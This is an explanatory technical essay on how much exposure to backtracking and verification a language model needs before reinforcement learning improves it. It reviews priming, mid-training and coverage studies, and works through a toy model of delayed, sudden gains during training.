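The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that Llama learned just as well from examples whose final answers were all wrong. This may be because priming only has to teach the model a habit of checking and retrying, while rewards later teach it to reach correct answers. Suppose an example for the target 32 contains an attempt at 30 + 4, a note that 34 is too high, and a second attempt that ends with a combination giving 31. A model that imitates it learns to try, compare and retry. When the model does the same on new puzzles during reinforcement learning, some attempts hit the target, and the checker rewards those.

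This makes it less likely that Claude simply taught Llama the solutions. But Claude's failed attempts still contain useful content, including plenty of correct arithmetic and perhaps some indication of which combinations are worth trying.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found that wrong answers were tolerable in other puzzles too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned to follow instructions, with rewards on eight kinds of puzzle. They then sorted its solutions to new puzzles into right and wrong, and used each set to prime a fresh copy of the original model. Correct and incorrect solutions moved the final score in the same direction on all but one of the puzzles where they could be compared. With the 7-billion-parameter version on Countdown, the two sets led to scores of 37.5% and 40.5%.

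In another test, the researchers shuffled their examples so that each puzzle came with the worked solution to a different one. On Countdown, and on a pattern puzzle called Arc 1D, the model then recovered only a negligible reward in the first 60 to 80 training updates and stagnated. In one answer, a model trained this way reaches 885, writes "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", goes back two steps, reaches 933 and accepts it. The formula it finally submits has little to do with any of that working. The model had kept the wording and outward form of backtracking, but its "check" no longer compared anything with the puzzle it was given. Priming examples can evidently reach a wrong answer and still be useful, as long as their reasoning is about the right problem.

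### How much backtracking to show

Cai and colleagues also made the comparison that was missing from the Llama priming experiments. They primed models on solutions with a fixed number of backtracks, including none, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. For Countdown and Sudoku, they generated the solutions with a conventional search program that explored one branch at a time, then took the path to the correct answer and inserted a chosen number of wrong turns. In one Countdown example with a target of 124, the solution subtracts 27 from 47 to get 20, multiplies by 10 to get 200, takes a false step to 153, returns to 200 and subtracts 76.

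In the third puzzle, Arc 1D, the solver sees rows of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and must find the rule and apply it to a new row. The researchers programmed a set of possible rules, and a backtrack meant trying a wrong rule first. The scores below are pass@1 after reinforcement learning.

| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
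| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc 1D | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Arc 1D | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Arc 1D | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
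| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

On Countdown, models primed with examples containing a single backtrack scored 21 to 31 percentage points higher than models primed with flawless solutions. Llama, given the same backtracking examples, ended up much closer to Qwen than it did in the comparison without priming. A search program wrote the examples, so the gain can't come from imitating a stronger language model's style. This is good evidence that backtracking itself helps reinforcement learning start to work on this kind of game.

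Priming with the wrong examples can also be worse than no priming. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen2.5-3B's Countdown score from 0.4% to 47.9%, nine points higher than with priming on flawless solutions and fifteen higher than with priming on examples containing three backtracks. Only someone who already knows the answer could write a flawless Countdown solution, and the model that imitated such solutions presumably learned to commit to a line of arithmetic without searching. It wrote 109 tokens on average, compared with 796 for the model primed with one backtrack per example. The example above is only a few lines long, so reinforcement learning probably taught the latter model to backtrack many times.

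Those longer answers may explain part of the gain from one backtrack, since they leave room for more attempts, but they can't explain the drop in score from one backtrack to three. The model primed with three backtracks wrote almost as much, averaging 745 tokens, and scored less than half as well.

On Sudoku, rewards alone failed completely. The unprimed 3-billion-parameter Qwen solved no boards before or after training, and its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting. Priming it with flawless solutions raised its score to 14.4%, and priming it with solutions containing five backtracks doubled that. One and ten backtracks both gave 0.0%, which doesn't fit any smooth relation between exposure and benefit. These results look more like training runs that collapsed, and Cai and colleagues describe training with too few or too many backtracks as potentially unstable. Llama's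 scores with one, five and ten backtracks were within four points of each other. Together, these results suggest that some backtracking helps on Sudoku, but I would be wary of any exact number.

On Arc 1D, flawless examples were best for all three models. With them, the small Qwen model went from 1.8% to 90.1%, compared with 23.4% from rewards alone. Most of the jump to 90.1% probably came from learning the rules that the researchers had programmed, which the examples spelled out. A model that knows the likely rules has less to search for, and practising wrong turns lowers its score by a few points.

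Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking in the training examples, with none needed for Arc 1D, one backtrack for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku. Three puzzles are little evidence for such a rule, and "harder" needs defining, since the untrained model did nearly as badly on Arc 1D as on Countdown. The puzzles differ in how many possibilities a solver has to explore once it knows the rules, and Sudoku, with its 30 to 60 empty cells, has the most. On that reading, the value of backtracking depends on how often a competent solver still has to guess. Some tasks hardly need backtracking. Reinforcement learning alone raised the small Qwen model from 19.9% to 71.2% on puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, and the answers that the researchers show from this training are short and direct.

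Two smaller checks extend the result. With Qwen3.5-2B, one backtrack was again best on Countdown, at 47.6% against 35.2% for none, 32.1% for two and 29.3% for three. That model was released in 2026, so the pattern is not confined to models from 2024, though this one is no larger. On the MATH dataset, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters reached 25.7% after priming with one backtrack and 20.8% after priming with none. This comparison is less clean than those on the puzzles because the examples without backtracks were the dataset's own solutions, while a much stronger Qwen model had rewritten the others to include an error and a recovery. The small model could have benefited from the stronger one's explanations as well as from the backtracking.

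### Adding the behaviours through pretraining text

Models in the priming experiments were both primed and tested on Countdown, so the results don't show whether a model could learn the behaviours from more ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues first measured how often such text contains them. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to classify 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text, and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even in these.

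The researchers then built two training sets from OpenWebMath:

1. The classifier marked whether each document showed each of the four behaviours.
2. Documents with the behaviours went into one set, and documents with minimal signs of them went into a control set.
3. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a passage of first-person thinking and an answer.
4. The researchers continued Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining on one set or the other, each containing 8.3 million tokens, and then ran reinforcement learning on Countdown.

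The version trained on behaviour-rich text did about as well as Qwen and kept using the behaviours throughout. The control version improved little and behaved much like the original Llama. 8.3 million tokens is a tiny amount of text by pretraining standards.

The control set partly addresses the concern that stronger models wrote the training material, because Qwen rewrote both sets in the same layout and at the same length. If Llama had only needed exposure to Qwen's prose, to mathematics, or to questions paired with answers, the Llama model trained on the control set should have caught up too.

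But the researchers instructed Qwen to include the target behaviours in the thinking when it rewrote the behaviour-rich set, and left this instruction out for the control. Qwen may therefore have added some of the backtracking that Llama was trained on. The source documents may also have differed, since a page that shows someone changing approach is more likely to be a worked problem than a list of definitions. The experiment shows that text with the behaviours prepares Llama for reinforcement learning much better than similar text without them. It doesn't establish whether unedited web pages would have the same effect, and their low natural rate of backtracking is a reason for doubt.

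Other studies vary which model writes the training text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, used a strong, fully trained model to insert reasoning traces into ordinary pretraining text for a weaker one. They report large improvements over standard training on difficult reasoning benchmarks, but the weaker model learns from the stronger one's abilities as well as its habits. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by training the model on its own solutions, generated using a variety of approaches. This also improved the results of later reinforcement learning, after which the model more often combined several approaches in one answer, although no mid-training example did so. The text therefore doesn't have to come from a stronger model, at least for teaching a variety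 of approaches, which is related to backtracking but distinct from it.

The control set does not address the other two doubts. Gandhi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning and tested the results only on Countdown, using only 3-billion-parameter models, which were already small when they came out in 2024. A larger model might show a behaviour often enough without having it added first. They also compared runs of only 250 steps, so even for Llama the result supports, at most, the claim that the behaviours are necessary when training is short.

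*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence from outside Countdown. The researchers applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then showed them problems they had previously got wrong, with their own wrong solutions. There were 100 problems each from MATH and the school-level set GSM8K. The training had neither led the models to correct themselves in Korean nor effectively improved their Korean reasoning. However, reasoning in Korean takes vocabulary and fluency as well as a habit of checking, so the missing precondition could be proficiency in Korean.

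### Mid-training Llama on 220 billion tokens

In *OctoThinker*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested the contrast between Qwen and Llama on mathematics. They trained the same two 3-billion-parameter base models with GRPO on moderately difficult problems. Qwen improved on many benchmarks, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama improved little overall and got worse on GSM8K. It typically began with a boxed final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

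That failure seems different from a lack of backtracking. A model that states its answer before doing any work has nothing to check, and it must first learn to reason before answering and to stop afterwards. The explanation from Countdown, that Llama tries too few alternatives, may therefore not apply to mathematics.

The researchers mid-trained Llama on different mixtures of 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. The quality of the mathematical web text mattered a great deal. MegaMath-Web-Pro brought significant gains, while FineMath brought only marginal ones, and Llama still boxed its answer first and repeated itself afterwards. Adding 10% short worked solutions did not change the results after reinforcement learning, but including a further 1% of instruction-following text brought some benefit. Adding 10% long reasoning traces, which may include reflection and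 backtracking, improved results significantly.

The long traces also made training unstable: answers suddenly became much longer and scores dropped. Instruction text didn't fix this. A more detailed prompt template made length grow more smoothly, and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept performance improving through 400 steps. Without these changes, someone could easily have concluded that exposure to long reasoning harms reinforcement learning.

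For the full version, the researchers mid-trained Llama models in two stages. The stable stage used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and nearly three quarters of the mixture was mathematical web text. The decay stage used another 20 billion tokens while the learning rate fell, and it split each model into three branches. In every branch, 70% of the mixture was the same web and instruction text. The other 30% was long reasoning traces in one branch, many of them from DeepSeek's models, short worked solutions in another, and a blend of the two in the third. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model follow.

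| Version | MATH-500 before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | Well below Qwen2.5-3B |
| After the stable stage | 22.4% | – |
| Long branch | 25.8% | On par with Qwen2.5-3B |
| Short branch | 31.4% | Slightly below the long branch |
| Hybrid branch | 30.8% | Slightly below the long branch |

The three branches differ only in the kind of solutions they contain, so comparing them is the closest thing here to a test of the behaviours. After reinforcement learning, the long branch did slightly better than the others, most clearly on difficult benchmarks, but with 1 billion parameters it did slightly worse. Since the short branch also came close to Qwen, most of Llama's improvement must have come from something the branches shared, probably a very large amount of good mathematical data.

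In the Countdown experiment, 8.3 million tokens were enough for the same Llama model to match Qwen. *OctoThinker* used over 26,000 times as much text to achieve this in mathematics. I think the tasks explain most of the difference. Countdown requires little more than arithmetic, which Llama could already do, so the model mainly lacked the habit of trying again. Competition problems also require knowledge of algebra, geometry and number theory, and backtracking can't supply a theorem that the model has never learned.

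The branches also show that a base model's score is a poor guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. The short branch scored almost six points higher than the long branch on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, but lower afterwards. In a separate run, checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same as base models, but the later one gained more from the same rewards. Mid-training had changed the model in a way that ordinary tests detected only after reinforcement learning.

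## Why a rare behaviour can delay improvement and then bring it quickly

A base model that backtracks in one answer in a hundred scores about the same as one that backtracks in one in ten thousand, because both write nearly all their answers without backtracking. But the second model could take almost a hundred times as long to improve under the same rewards. Rewards can only strengthen a behaviour in answers that contain it, so the behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is. The simple mathematical model below can estimate how long the delay lasts and how steep the later rise is. It is an original calculation, not a published result, and it leaves out much of what happens in a real training run.

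### A model with a single behaviour

Suppose a language model answers one problem many times. A share b of its answers contains some behaviour, such as testing both roots of √(x + 6) = x. Answers without the behaviour are correct with probability q, and answers with it are correct with probability q + D. The average reward is then

$$J = q + D\,b$$

Training doesn't change b directly. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two options, only the difference z between their logits matters:

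$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{db}{dz} = b(1-b)$$

The plain policy gradient, the simplest rule in this kind of reinforcement learning, moves z in proportion to how much the average reward would rise. That gives a speed of D·b(1 − b) for z. Multiplying by b(1 − b) again gives the speed of b itself:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = D\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

The factor b appears twice because rarity slows growth in two ways. A rare behaviour turns up in few answers, so it rarely earns a reward, and the same increase in its logit adds less probability. At 0.01%, b therefore grows nearly ten thousand times more slowly than at 1%.

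*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that, for any number of options, each option's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. With two options, the logits move in opposite directions, which doubles the speed but does not change the curve's shape. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that training a language model can reasonably be treated as continuous when each step is small. The calculation here shares two of that paper's stated simplifications, exact gradients and a single input.

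Other training rules slow down less. The natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how much it changes the model's probabilities. With one logit, this means dividing the gradient by b(1 − b), so b grows at a rate of D·b(1 − b) and follows a logistic curve, like an epidemic spreading through a population.

GRPO lies between the two. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation that it divides by is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) sets out. If an answer is correct exactly when it contains the behaviour, then p equals b and D is 1, and the growth rate becomes

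$$\frac{db}{dt} = \big(b(1-b)\big)^{1.5}$$

The table gives the time that b takes to reach 50% under each rule, with D set to 1.

| Rule | Growth rate of b | From 1% | From 0.01% | Share of the run from 1% spent below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | D·b²(1 − b)² | 108 | 10,017 | 88% |
| Divided by standard deviation | (b(1 − b))^1.5 | 20 | 200 | 73% |
| Natural gradient | D·b(1 − b) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 52% |

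These numbers are comparable only within a row, because a unit of time can correspond to a different amount of training under each rule. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer multiplies the wait by about 93 under the plain gradient, by 10 with the division and by 2 under the natural gradient. Reducing the benefit D to 0.1 makes the plain and natural gradient runs take ten times as long.

The plain run from 1% spends 95 of its 108 units below 10%, then takes another 27 units to climb from 10% to 90%. The run from 0.01% makes the same climb in the same time, but only after about 10,000 units below 10%. Rarity lengthens the delay without making the climb any faster. The climb looks sudden on a chart of the whole run because the flat stretch before it is so much longer.

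### What two options leave out

Real models choose among many ways of answering, and a fairly good one can delay learning of the best. Mei and Osband give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, where the policy starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. At the start, the second-best action's logit grows more than four times as fast as the best one's because the policy chooses that action more often. The plain gradient moves the policy towards choosing a worse action almost all the time, and the policy takes over 7,000 iterations to escape. A model could similarly settle on a decent shortcut long before it learns to check its work.

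*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for some problems, gradient ascent with a softmax policy takes at least a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region. If every action starts out equally likely, the number of actions equals one over the best action's initial probability, as in the plain rule.

But such delays depend on the algorithm. Mei and Osband modify the gradient to give little or no weight to rare actions that do worse than average. With this change, when the policy almost always picks a bad action, their bound on the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of the best action's initial disadvantage. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proposes an objective whose gradient doesn't vanish when success is unlikely. In a small example, the policy first moves from errors to a fallback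 response and only later towards success.

The toy model also lets b rise to 100%, which a penalty for drifting from the reference model may prevent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate under GRPO converges to a fixed point above the reference model's rate. Unlike the toy model, real networks share parameters between problems, so learning to check roots on easy equations probably makes checking more common on hard ones. This could considerably shorten the delay before improvement.

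### Groups that never contain the behaviour

The equations average over every answer the model might give, but real training samples a few. The chance that a group of G answers contains the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − b)^G.

| Answers per group | Behaviour at 1% | Behaviour at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 128 | 72% | 1.3% |

If every correct answer needs the behaviour, a group without it has no correct answers, and the model learns nothing from it. Under the plain gradient, this makes progress uneven more than slow, because the few groups that contain the behaviour raise its logit enough to make up for the rest.

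Small groups also remove most of the benefit that GRPO seemed to get from dividing by the standard deviation. One correct answer in a group of four gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the model produces such answers 1% or 0.01% of the time, so the extra weight on success stops growing as success becomes rarer. Averaged over many groups of four, GRPO follows almost exactly the plain rule, but 1.7 times as fast. Starting from 0.01%, it needs about 5,800 units with groups of four and about 900 with groups of 128. The 200 units in the first table apply only to groups large enough to contain several successes.

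Groups that provide no training signal are common in practice. The technical report on *SRPO* (2025), a training method from the Chinese company Kuaishou, says that in nearly half of the groups in its batches, every answer received the same reward. It attributes this mostly to easy problems that the model always solved. After each pass through the data, the developers therefore removed the problems that the model had answered correctly every time. They kept those it had answered wrongly every time, reasoning that it might be able to solve some of them later.

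Some developers also discard problems with low pass rates, as Microsoft did in training its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Suppose a developer samples 128 answers to each problem from the base model and drops any problem without a correct one. If the behaviour a problem needs appears in 1% of answers, the problem has a 72% chance of staying in the training set, but if it appears in 0.01%, the chance is 1.3%.

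Under the plain rule without the filter, a problem that starts at 0.01% takes about 93 times as long as one that starts at 1%, but the model would solve it with enough training. With the filter, the run almost never trains on that problem. The filter turns a gradual dependence on exposure into a cut-off, which an observer could easily mistake for evidence that exposure is strictly necessary. A small increase in exposure before the filter is applied could then bring a whole class of problems into training at once. The cut-off is less sharp if training on easier problems teaches the same behaviour, especially if the developer later samples the discarded problems again.

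### Coverage and the cost of finding good answers

Theorists study the same question under the name of coverage, meaning how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the base model π_ref with the best policy π*:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

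Here x is a problem, y is a complete answer, and "best" means earning the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one by chance. If there were only two possible answers and the best policy nearly always chose the one with the behaviour, the coefficient would be about 100 when the base model shows the behaviour 1% of the time and about 10,000 at 0.01%. These figures are close to the plain rule's waits of 108 and 10,017, although they are numbers of samples rather than training times.

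The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The policy is a softmax over fixed features of the answer, as if training changed only the last layer of the network.
2. This class of policies contains the best policy.
3. The learning algorithm can find out about the model only by drawing answers from it, though it may draw from any policy in the class.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that works on every such problem must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient. The drift penalty and the number of features limit this growth.

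The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. The algorithm can find it either by searching blindly through the parameter settings, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features, or by sampling from the base model until it appears.

Poor coverage increases the computation needed, but not necessarily the number of answers that must be graded. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only a moderate number of graded answers however poor the base model is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which also needs few graded answers and draws a number of samples polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It samples many answers from the base model but uses rewards only for those that would reveal something new. In mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no work, needing fewer grades helps little, and most of the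 work is in sampling.

The theorem supports the claim that a good base model is necessary within a realistic budget, but not that one is strictly necessary, since more sampling can make up for poor coverage. It is a worst-case result about complete answers. Under an extra assumption about the best policy, the same researchers show that an algorithm exploring step by step can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. Token coverage is much easier to achieve because the probability of a complete answer is a product of many token probabilities, and can be tiny even if no single token is unlikely.

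### How pretraining produces coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when predicting text gives a model good coverage in the first place. They define a coverage profile, which compares the trained model with the distribution π that its training text came from:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The hat denotes the trained model. Lower values of Cov₁₀₀ are better, and a value of 5% means that 5% of answers drawn from the training distribution are at least a hundred times less likely under the model than under that distribution.

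In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best. The coverage profile determines how well this works. With roughly N samples, the loss in reward compared with a chosen target policy is proportional to Cov_N measured against that policy, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. No such result exists for reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite ample evidence, including Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, that current reinforcement learning methods can fail without coverage, but they acknowledge that the minimal conditions for success are unclear.

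Average prediction error, the usual measure of pretraining, can fail to show a loss of coverage because it averages over all text, while coverage depends on the rare answers to which the model assigns far too little probability. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the average mismatch with the training distribution kept shrinking during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest error may therefore pick a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. This could help explain why base-model scores predicted later gains so poorly in *OctoThinker*.

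By their main theorem, the badly covered share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, at a rate that depends on how rich the class of models is. Unlike the usual bounds on prediction error, this bound doesn't grow directly with the length of the answers. The theorem holds when some model in the class matches the training distribution exactly, training finds the best fit to the data, and problems in both stages come from the same distribution.

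In the theory's simplest example, a model estimates the small true frequency p* of an event by counting how often it occurs in the training text. With far fewer than 1/p* training examples, the event probably never occurs, so the model gives it a probability of zero. With several times 1/p* examples, the estimate is very likely at least half the true frequency. If a behaviour occurs in one document in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 documents has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, whereas a set of 100,000 will contain about ten. A language model can generalise from related text, so the real transition should be smoother.

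Chen, Huang and colleagues use this example to show that coverage can be good even when the prediction error is infinite, since missing an event with frequency p* lowers coverage by at most p*. But if only one document in 10,000 contains backtracking, a model that never backtracks could have a nearly perfect coverage profile and still fail on exactly the problems that need it. The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the training distribution already produces successful answers to the task reasonably often. That assumption is about exposure, so the theory is not independent proof that exposure is necessary.

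The theory is also about good answers rather than particular reasoning behaviours. The researchers note that covering the final answer alone, a weaker condition, is enough for best-of-N when nobody checks the reasoning behind it.

### Gradual curves

Published training curves show both slow and sudden improvement. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Average accuracy across puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%.

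Xie and colleagues concluded that there was probably no sudden "aha moment" during reinforcement learning. Reflection, exploration and verification were already visible by step 10. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, and answers grew almost linearly, from about 500 tokens to 2,000 after 1,000 steps.

The toy model predicts no long wait in such a case, because the behaviour starts out fairly common. The researchers used a version of Qwen already fine-tuned to follow instructions, though the base version produced nearly identical curves. They also found that answers containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than answers without them, while answers containing "recheck" earned lower ones. This is only a correlation, and "recheck" may simply mark problems the model was struggling with, but D may still differ between behaviours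 and can be negative.

*SRPO* started from Qwen2.5-32B, which showed little checking or reflection early in training. The number of answers with phrases suggesting rechecking, hesitation or a new approach again rose gradually as training progressed. The list of phrases includes "but" and "maybe", which raises the same doubt as R1-Zero's word counts. Kou and colleagues found that two other reward-only models from the same base hardly ever wrote "wait", so "wait" is unlikely to account for much of the increase.

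The subject of the training problems also mattered, even with the same base model and earlier exposure. When trained only on mathematics, the model developed careful step-by-step checking and tried it on programming tasks too. Its answers stayed short when it was trained only on programming, and it developed little explicit reasoning, although its programming scores improved. In the toy model, D was presumably larger for mathematics, where the language model had to work towards a result in writing, than for programs it could write straight out.

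A gradual average can also hide sudden changes on single problems. Suppose a training set contains problems whose necessary behaviours start at frequencies spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1% down to 0.01%. Under the plain rule, the model learns the problems starting at 1% after about 100 units, those at 0.1% after about 1,000, and those at 0.01% after about 10,000. The model improves suddenly on each problem, but each tenfold increase in training adds the same share of solved problems. The average therefore rises in proportion to the logarithm of training, a log-linear shape like that of MAI-Thinking-1's curve. For the same reason, smooth word counts in Logic-RL don't rule out jumps on particular puzzles.

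### A run with a cliff

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this averaging by training on narrow families of similar problems. One family came from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have learned its syntax in pretraining. The model had to write a program that accepted only robots whose tape contained a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each.

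GRPO with a reward only for programs that passed every test got nowhere, as expected when every group scores zero. The researchers then trained in two phases:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This score rose and then levelled off, while the rate of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%.
2. They switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it shot up to nearly 100%.

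Each step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. A success rate of 0.01% therefore gives about one correct program every 13 steps. The toy model predicts this pattern for a very rare behaviour: a long wait with a few scattered successes, then a steep climb. Qwen's earlier shift on Countdown came near step 30, in a run where the useful behaviours were common from the start.

The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles, and in the Qwen3 model on a set of programs simulating bouncing balls. Qwen3 could already solve a few of the bouncing-ball problems, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the beginning. Its success rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

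Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for what happens when small networks memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because in the original phenomenon networks do well on the training examples long before they do well on new ones, whereas here the success rate on the training problems themselves stayed low and then jumped.

Attempts to shorten the wait help show what caused it. Replaying the model's own past successes made the jump come sooner, which fits the idea that successes were too rare, although the model then converged more slowly. Practice on an intermediate family of puzzles also worked in some cases. The model went on to master the sequence puzzles after training on pattern-matching puzzles, but not after training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number. Apparently the practice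 had to make the relevant skill more common, and general experience with the game wasn't enough. On one harder family, partial credit also failed, and the rate of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

The researchers tracked correct programs but did not count verification or backtracking, so the runs do not show that either behaviour caused the jump. The rare behaviour may instead have been a particular construction for matching sequences.

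### Jumps that come from the scoring

An all-or-nothing score can by itself make steady progress look sudden, because a program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets no credit. If a model passes each test independently with probability a, it passes all 20 with probability a²⁰.

| Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
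| 99% | 82% |

If a program must pass 20 independent tests, raising its chance of passing each one from 50% to 80% raises its chance of passing them all from almost zero to only about 1%. Going from 80% to 99% on each test then raises that chance to about 82%. The same arithmetic applies to a long derivation in which every step has to be right. Sun and colleagues saw this effect in the first phase of a real run, when the model passed a growing share of tests but almost none of its programs passed them all.

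All-or-nothing scoring probably doesn't explain the whole of the later jump. The partial score had levelled off well before then, so the full score wasn't simply hiding steady improvement. Unlike a score applied afterwards, an all-or-nothing reward also affects learning. It gives no credit for nearly correct programs, which helps to create a real delay. To separate this delay from the effect of scoring, researchers would need to track the partial score throughout the wait and the jump.

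### Sudden over what?

A cliff in one training run is not the same as a sudden advance in AI. "Sudden" can refer to at least four scales:

- Training steps: a run stays flat for a long time, then improves within a small part of its length.
- Exposure: models that differ slightly in how much of a behaviour they saw end up far apart after the same reinforcement learning.
- Model generations: a developer's next model is much better than earlier ones would have led people to expect.
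- Calendar time: capabilities rise a great deal within weeks or months.

Under the plain rule, a long wait during training also means a sharp threshold in exposure when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose each model trains for 1,000 units and b starts in proportion to exposure. A behaviour that starts at 0.05% finishes at about 0.1%, while one that starts at 0.2% finishes at 99.8%. Almost all of this difference in final values arises between starting values of 0.100% and 0.103%.

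Under the natural gradient, the same difference in starting rates matters less. Training that raises a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% would raise one that starts at 0.05% to 33% and one that starts at 0.2% to 67%. A jump in results between 0.1% and 1% exposure, like the one found in a controlled experiment, may therefore depend as much on the algorithm and the length of the run as on the exposure itself. Small samples, shared parameters and problems of varying difficulty should blur the threshold further, while a pass-rate filter could sharpen it.

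A threshold in exposure produces a jump between generations only if a developer's next model crosses it. If the share of reasoning text grows a little with each model, one generation may gain nothing from reinforcement learning and the next may gain a lot, even though the data changed only gradually. If the developer also trains much longer, even a model below the old threshold may improve. A benchmark that mixes many skills, each with its own threshold, would show a smoother rise.

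How quickly people see improvement depends on how soon one model follows another. Sun and colleagues needed about three days to run 1,000 steps on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the 450-step wait before their model improved lasted roughly a day and a third. Anyone who saw only the finished model would have missed both the wait and the rapid improvement that followed. If two generations of models came out a few months apart, the public could still see a sudden jump, even if performance had improved smoothly throughout the training of each.

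## How much exposure is enough, and what reinforcement learning adds to it

How much a model needs to learn in pretraining depends on what reinforcement learning can add. If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, pretraining has to teach nearly everything the model will later use. If it can also combine familiar steps into new solutions, pretraining only has to teach the steps, and a little exposure to each might be enough.

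### When the base model gets 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

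The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it at several points during training.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
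| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by about three points. On unseen problems from the same collection, pass@256 fell by five points.

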